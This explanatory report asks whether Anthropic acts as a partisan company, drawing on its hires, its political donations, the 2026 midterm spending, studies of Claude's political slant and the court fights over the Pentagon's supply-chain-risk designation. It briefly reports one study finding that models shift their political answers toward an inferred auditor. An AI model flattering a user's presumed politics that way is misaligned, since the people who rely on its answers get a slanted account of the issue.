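Employees' donations would also be a weak test, because much of the technology industry remains traditionally Democratic (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

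### Hires from both parties

The accusers have stronger evidence in the hires. By mid-2025, Anthropic had hired at least four people from Biden's administration, and The Daily Beast presented them as proof that "now the Dems have their own AI company". The table lists them alongside the company's hires with Republican backgrounds.

| Person | Government background | Role at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
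| Elizabeth Kelly | Biden's National Economic Council | Head of beneficial deployments, from March 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator on Biden's National Security Council | Head of national security policy, from 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | Biden's special adviser on AI | Adviser, by mid-2025 |
| Benjamin Merkel | Biden's liaison to the Senate | Legislative analyst, by mid-2025 |
| Roy Blunt | Republican senator from Missouri | National security advisory board, from 2025 |
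| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House | Board member, from February 2026 |
| Anthony Cimino | Republican staff of a House committee | Head of federal affairs, by 2026 |
| Mary Croghan | Office of Cabinet Affairs in Trump's first term | Brought in by 2026 |

The timing explains part of the pattern. When a party loses the White House, its officials need jobs, while the winning party's experts are taking jobs in government. An AI company looking for people with recent government experience in early 2025 would mostly have found Democrats. Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan had also worked on AI or technology policy, so they would have been obvious candidates even for an employer with no political preference.

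Merkel's hiring is harder to explain this way. A former Biden liaison to the Senate would be useful mainly for his contacts, and Republicans controlled the Senate in 2025.

An episode from June 2025 also supports the accusers' case. The Information reported that after months of searching, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. After more internal discussion, it called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration and on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. Clark said the company was adding another person in Washington, who would report to Heck, but declined to give that person's party.

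Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as doubts about the candidate, but it knew by then that its Biden-era hires had annoyed Trump's AI officials. A firm that cared mainly about influence in Washington would have hired this Republican or another one for the job. The episode suggests that Anthropic was more comfortable with Democrats, rather naive about politics, or perhaps both. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company is an expert at regulatory capture.

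Liddell, who had helped run Trump's White House, joined Hastings on the board four months after Sacks's accusation. A critic could dismiss the appointment as an attempt to repair the damage, but it still matters more than most others in the table because board members, unlike advisers, help supervise the company.

### Anthropic's $40 million

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit led by strategists from both parties that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the announcement that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent vast sums opposing such rules. It also wrote that the policies it listed as priorities "aren't partisan." Most were ones it already supported, such as transparency rules and chip controls.

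Public First Action has three allied super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third is called Public First. Most journalists assumed that Anthropic's money would pay for the super PACs' advertisements.

Anthropic had restricted its gift so that nobody could use it to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Neither the company nor the nonprofit had mentioned the restriction in public, and Anthropic did so only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer thought the mistaken belief that the money could be spent on elections had probably helped Public First, by making it look like a match for its much richer opponents.

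In July the company gave another $20 million, this time disclosing the terms. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the two gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

Even with this restriction, Anthropic's gifts could allow Public First Action to spend more of other donors' money on elections. The group is a type of nonprofit that may take part in elections so long as this isn't its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on educating the public, it may spend nearly $40 million of other donors' money on elections. If that other money were all it had, it could spend less than half of it on elections.

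Education and campaigning are also hard to tell apart. In one advertisement, the group said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", a Democrat, and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement may count as education for tax purposes because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote, but most viewers would probably take it as support for Gottheimer.

Anthropic was an important donor to Public First Action but not the only one. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and a quarter of that came from Anthropic. The July gift raised Anthropic's share to at most 40%. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs the group, denied that it was Anthropic's tool and told Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million before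 the company gave anything.

People connected with Anthropic could give to elections directly. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of Federal Election Commission records for The Intercept, reports that Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network, which supports candidates of both parties. This is almost five times what the Examiner found he had given to Democrats.

### Leading the Future

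Leading the Future, the network that Public First was set up to counter, also has a branch for each party: Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the network's largest donors, based on federal filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave $25 million with his wife, Anna.

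Brown and colleagues report that Brockman, Andreessen and another donor to Leading the Future, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, are also major donors to Trump. But Leading the Future has spent money to elect Democrats, which a Republican front would not do, so a backer's other donations do not necessarily reveal what an organisation is for. Anyone who accepts this defence of Leading the Future should also accept it for Public First.

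Both networks borrowed their method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry set up. As Sledge explains it, a Fairshake-style group raises a huge sum, uses it to punish candidates who want to regulate the industry, and gives money to friendly ones in either party. Such a group chooses candidates by their position on its issue rather than by their party.

### The contest over Alex Bores

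Both networks spent more on a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan than on any other race. One of the candidates, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers. Leading the Future opposed his original bill, accepted a weaker version, and then set out to defeat him when he ran for Congress.

By February 2026 Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic branch had responded with $450,000, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the end of the race, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. The race drew more than $40 million of outside money, making it the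 most expensive House primary of the year.

Bores called the race a fight of "one ideology versus another". Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Vlasto was largely right about where the support came from, though Anthropic's own gift could not legally pay for it. But the race is evidence against the accusation of partisanship. The district is one of the most Democratic in the country, so a Democrat was going to win the seat whoever won the primary. Spending $15 million on the primary makes sense only if the donors cared which Democrat won, because it could not help the party take a seat from Republicans.

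It may not have mattered much even then, because Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman who had supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Carson had said before the vote, "We win either way." If he meant it, his network spent $15 million trying to elect an ally only slightly better than Lasher. A more likely motive, which Larsen gave for his own pledge, was to stop Leading the Future from making an example of someone who had regulated AI.

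### The November results

After June the networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

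The races in which they did take risks show which parties they were willing to help:

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1M against Bores | About $15M for Bores | Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8M for Darline Graham (R), jointly with a group that promotes data centres | | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
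| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Sam Forstag (D) |

Of these races, Florida's fits the accusation of partisanship least well. Moskowitz was a sitting Democratic congressman in a close race, and control of the House was at stake that year. The network that Andreessen helps fund supported him, while the one that Amodei helps fund spent more than three times as much trying to replace him with a Republican. Defending Our Values also helped a Republican senator keep his seat in Nebraska, although his opponent was an independent.

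These sums are small beside the $15 million for Bores, and an accuser could say that a Democratic front would spend a little on Republicans for appearances. But a front could have done that in safe seats without hurting the Democrats. It would not have risked Moskowitz's seat, which he won by about five points, to improve its image.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That was a record for the industry but only about 2% of the outside spending reported in all House and Senate races, which totaled $3.69 billion according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

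The spending achieved little. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, as Democrats won control of Congress. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates its own success, since Bores and Singer, the two candidates it spent most on in these races, both lost. The defeats also had other causes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and Andrews had mocked her opponent as "Data Center Darline".

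Either network can still produce an impressive record by counting safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A politician who knows this has less reason to fear the AI networks in 2028 than at the start of 2026. By October, Altman had concluded that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

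### From ties to conclusions

Donations are good evidence of sympathies. Amodei wanted Harris to win, Moskovitz has spent heavily trying to defeat Trump, and Anthropic seems to have been more at ease with Democrats than with Republicans in 2025. Republican officials had good reason to expect the company's leaders to be unfriendly to Trump.

To show that Anthropic is partisan, and not only sympathetic to the Democratic Party, critics would need to identify an act that helped the party and that the company's concern about AI would not explain. Its policy record contains no such act. Anthropic opposed the moratorium in Trump's budget bill, but so did nearly every Republican senator in the end, and in 2024 it had refused to support the original version of SB 1047, a Democrat's bill. The campaign money isn't one either, because it could not win the Democrats a seat in Bores's race and could have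 lost them one in Singer's.

Money and hires can also get a company heard by people in power. Companies that want this access usually give to both parties so that they have it whoever wins. Public First's two-party structure helps to clear Anthropic of working for the Democrats, but it is also what one would expect from a company buying influence for commercial reasons, so Anthropic can't use it to answer the charge of regulatory capture. Leading the Future, whose donors also support both parties and would profit from light regulation, can't use this defense either.

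None of these ties affects whether a policy is sound. The merits of the RAISE Act depend on what its incident reports cost and what officials can do with them, not on Larsen's pledge of money to Bores. Likewise, Brockman's gifts to Trump are not an argument against a single national standard.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which will give Anthropic a chance to do the party a substantial favour. If Anthropic supports a Democratic AI bill that it would have opposed had Republicans written it, its accusers will have direct evidence of partisanship, which the $174 million in donations from other people does not provide.

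## Are Claude's answers politically slanted?

### Two meanings of "woke AI"

"Woke AI" can mean a chatbot whose answers lean left, or a law that requires attention to bias or discrimination, such as Colorado's. Either can exist without the other.

Sacks's October 2025 posts fit the legal meaning better, because his phrase "Woke AI and other AI regulations" treats woke AI as a kind of regulation. But many people thought he meant Claude itself. 404 Media summarised the charge as Anthropic "producing 'woke AI'", and Amodei responded by citing studies of Claude's replies.

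SB 53 contains almost nothing about bias or discrimination. It defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and doesn't require anyone to test a model for bias. The closest provision is a plan for a public computing cluster to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The plan places no duty on developers, though a conservative may dislike the word "equitable".

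In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order barring agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI. Language models the government buys must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and a vendor that loses a contract for breaking them pays to remove its system.

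The ban on partisan judgements covers only what developers do on purpose, so a company whose model picked up a political lean from its training text may not have broken it. The order also sets no test for neutrality. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who had already tried to measure ideological bias, complained in *AI's Political Architecture* in late 2025 that the administration had not explained how to define or measure it.

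### Two studies from early 2025

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, scored 20 chat models on four things:

- whether their wording was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, using 2,000 partisan phrases such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants"
- whether their policy recommendations leaned left or right
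- how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures from each side of politics
- how they scored on three political quizzes.

Rozado ranked the 20 models by the average of their four scores, and all of them leaned left to some degree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's main model, had the sixth-smallest lean, Claude 3 Opus the eighth and Claude 3 Haiku the thirteenth. Google made both the model with the smallest lean and the one with the largest, so a model's maker did not reliably predict its score.

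Each measure has a weakness. Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday speech, as Rozado acknowledges. An OpenAI model labelled the recommendations and the descriptions of public figures, so that model's own political lean could have affected the results. Quizzes make a model choose from fixed answers, which users seldom ask it to do.

In May 2025 Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford asked the public to judge instead. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. They made 180,126 judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model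 Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models from seven. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in those from Musk's xAI, so Anthropic's ranked third at worst.

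The two studies contradict each other about Google and xAI. Rozado ranked an early Grok second-best and Gemini last, while the public saw Google's models as the most neutral and xAI's as among the most slanted. Changes in the models may explain part of the difference. A model can also take a left-wing position in bland language, which readers would notice even though counting phrases would not detect it.

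Readers can make mistakes too, because an accurate answer may look biased to someone who dislikes it. Harrison reports that Hall accepts this limit. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta and to the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, on unrelated matters. There is no sign in his results that these ties led him to single out Anthropic. When he and his colleagues repeated the study in late summer 2025, people rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models and Gemini the only one without a noticeable left-wing lean.

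### Anthropic's own test

A month after Sacks's posts, Anthropic published its own test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. Another AI model graded the two replies together. If one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair counted against the model being tested.

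Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 but above GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic sensibly counted refusals separately, since a model that refused every political request would treat both sides alike. Opus refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 3%, while Grok refused almost none.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, so the grades may be biased. Anthropic checked some of them with GPT-5, which agreed in 92% of cases, more often than human graders had agreed in a similar exercise. The check covered only 250 prompts, and the two graders differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. Hall objects that AI graders often disagree with the American public about what is slanted. If both graders lean left, they can agree and miss the same bias.

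The comparison was also uneven. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its own app, which tell Claude to be balanced on politics, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any such instructions. Anthropic admits that these can make an appreciable difference. Gemini still beat Claude, but the set-up may explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI had announced a month earlier, also using its own test, that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its previous models.

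By October 2026 Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) is an audit by The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated website, which could not find how many prompts Anthropic had used or what had graded them. The site ran its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and graders from Google and Alibaba judged Sonnet and Haiku even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is encouraging, but 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate as low as 82%.

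The prompts usually reveal which side the user is on, so the test shows whether Claude helps a conservative as well as it helps a progressive. Even a perfect score would show much less about what Claude tells someone who asks an open question.

### Outsiders' tests in 2026

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models to answer the open questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in no more than 30 words each (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, shown here beside the scores from Anthropic's test of older models.

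| Model family | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test (2025) | Left-leaning arguments only, Post's test (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 97% | 7% |
| Grok (xAI) | 96% | 40% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 94–95% | 43% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 89% | 80% |
| Llama (Meta) | 66% | Not tested |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | Not tested | 50% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% |

The four companies that appear in both tests rank in the same order. The Post had no reason to flatter Anthropic, so this is some reassurance that Anthropic did not distort the ranking by grading itself. But it doesn't show that the 95% figure describes Claude well, because a model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still give only the case against when someone simply asks about it.

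Claude and Grok differ very little, by a single answer if the Post used all 30 original questions. But Grok sometimes gave only right-leaning arguments and Claude never did, so Claude's overall lean was a little larger than the table suggests.

Anthropic replied that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context. However, Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same tight 30-word limit. A better objection is that the Post used the developer interface, which lacks the instructions on political balance that Claude receives in Anthropic's app. The results therefore apply more directly to products that other companies build on Claude than to the app.

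The Post's scoring also assumes that a neutral answer gives both sides. Gemini even gave an argument for using the military to conquer territory, which no other model did. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus, and a model's answers shouldn't have to suggest otherwise. So a lower figure in the table isn't always better. But this can hardly justify OpenAI's 80%, because many of the questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, depend on values.

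Academic studies take longer to publish, so they tend to cover older models. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models a 62-question political quiz, scored from −2 on the left to +2 on the right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o scored between −1.10 and −1.18. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 were slightly further left at −1.23, and Llama 4 Maverick was closest to the centre at −0.42. When the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican, the answers moved right, most of all in the models that started furthest left. The models may treat anyone who gives them a political quiz as a left-leaning academic and answer accordingly. A conservative who mentions their politics may therefore see less slant than the tests measure.

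*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments models put first. On economic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened with a left-wing argument 59.4% of the time, about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash (59.8%) and GPT-4o (61.1%). Grok 4 was closer to even, at 52.3%.

What counts as neutral also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study for Sweden's 2026 election, in which researchers gave Claude and five other models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues. They compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions and found that the models were usually near the middle. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. But the middle of Swedish politics is well to the left of the American middle on issues such as public healthcare, so this finding wouldn't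 reassure many Republicans.

*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compared 31 models with voters, judges and legislators, and found that a small overall lean often came from extreme views on different topics that cancelled out in the average. A user who asks about only one of those topics would get the extreme view.

The most dramatic result of the 2026 campaign came from a test of Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, not Claude. Researchers told the two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). This method exaggerates slant, because a model that has to choose may give the same answer every time even if its preference is slight. Anthropic's *Preparing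 for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimated that only about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on how to vote. The company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added that such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures, where voters know little about their options and a slanted answer could matter more.

### Does Claude lean further left than its rivals?

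Claude leans left on most of these American tests, so conservative complaints about its answers have some basis. But the accusation singles out Anthropic, and none of the tests that included Claude put it furthest to the left. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), summing up earlier research, describes Claude as representative of a left-of-centre tendency among leading models. In 2025 Promptfoo gave several models 2,500 political statements and found that all of them leaned left, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026).

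Claude's lean is also poor evidence that Anthropic wanted one. Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. So the cause is probably something the industry shares, such as the text that models learn from. Rozado found only a mild lean in models that had completed just the first stage of training, and thinks later training may unintentionally amplify it.

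Anthropic can still reduce the lean, whatever caused it. Gemini's results suggest that a developer can get a model to present both sides of most political questions, and in June 2026 Claude did so only 57% of the time. It is fair to criticize Anthropic for this, but the same criticism applies to most of the industry and, on the Post's figures, most of all to OpenAI.

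## Were the government's actions against Anthropic political retaliation?

The government can stop buying a company's product for almost any reason, but it can't punish the company for its speech. In 2026, two federal courts considered which of these the Trump administration had done to Anthropic, and they gave different answers.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, relied mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it the $200 million agreement in July 2025. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for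 lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do.

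Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had offered exceptions if officials called for permission when they needed one. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier answering the phone. But Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. That month an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, but Michael cited the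 incident as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working in a crisis.

By then both sides were arguing in public. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the second would compel Anthropic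 to supply the same model that the first would bar from government use as a security risk.

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

### Trump's order and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out.

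About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and called its position "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and move to a "more patriotic" service. He announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Agencies with no part in the dispute complied within hours. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance home loans, said it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything "ASAP", "per POTUS". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

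The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two different laws:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence procurement law that Congress wrote in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
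| What the Pentagon may exclude the supplier from | National security systems | Contracts and subcontracts for a wider range of information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

Neither law supported Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later admitted that he had no statutory authority for it.

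Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit in Washington exclusive power to review exclusions under the 2018 law. In the California case, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. She noted in her ruling, reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the government had never before applied that designation to a domestic company.

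On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed the needs of the military during a war with Iran against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as Fox News reported. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges already believed that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation.

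### The California ruling

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way anyway, not merely that it could have.

The government argued that a company bargaining over a contract isn't engaged in protected speech. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, because Anthropic had been publicly discussing how far the government should use powerful AI in war and surveillance. In siding with Anthropic, which Trump had called radical left, she cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision in favour of the National Rifle Association, a conservative group that had accused a New York regulator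 of pressing insurers to stop working with it.

The government didn't dispute that its actions would discourage speech. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stayed in place.

The main dispute was over motive. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Lin took this to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been polite. Her reading is debatable, because Trump's complaint that Anthropic wanted to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service" sounds like it was about the contract.

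The better evidence for her conclusion is Michael's four-page memo, the government's only detailed justification for the designation. Michael listed Anthropic's contract terms among his reasons, but he also wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A newspaper interview doesn't make software more likely to fail, so it's odd to list one as a security risk unless the department was angry about it.

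The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the disputed restrictions had been in place for two years and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public. She also pointed out that the government had changed its argument and now feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude, whatever the contract said. If that was the concern, accepting Hegseth's terms wouldn't have removed it, so Anthropic's refusal can't explain the punishment.

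Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence on the government's side. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic and cut it off from other agencies unless it accepted his terms. This suggests a private refusal would also have brought a severe response. Lin could reply that the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks, but that doesn't show that Hegseth would have spared a company that refused in private.

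Lin's reasoning about security was stronger. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government had no contrary evidence and dropped the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

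The process was also poor. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, although the department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The record contained no explanation of why milder measures wouldn't work.

Lin concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government. She ruled for the company on free speech, due process and the section 3252 designation, but rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

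Lin's ruling doesn't establish that the motive was partisan, because retaliation for criticism is illegal regardless of the critic's politics. Anthropic had also argued that the government discriminated against its viewpoint, but Lin didn't decide that question.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepted that companies may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

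Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

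Katsas began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse can count as manipulation.

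On this reading, Anthropic's motives are irrelevant. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but ruling that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch didn't help its case much, because the military will need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic decides how to train them.

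This security argument is more careful than the one in Michael's memo because it doesn't assume that Anthropic would commit sabotage. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude any of them, and the argument doesn't explain why the Pentagon chose Anthropic.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found no due process violation, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March and considered the company's response before confirming the decision in June.

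The Pentagon's reasons in both cases came largely from Michael's memo, but the two courts reached opposite conclusions about motive, partly because they considered different speech. The D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's support for regulation, which can't have been the main cause of the punishment, because the company had backed AI laws for years while winning government work. Lin considered Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute, which was much closer in time to the punishment and which Michael mentioned in writing.

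The two courts also reviewed different actions, with Lin considering Trump's order to the whole government and Hegseth's boycott, and the D.C. Circuit considering an exclusion from one department's supply chain. Officials could have had a lawful reason for the narrower measure and still have acted illegally when they went further. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which covers only adversaries.

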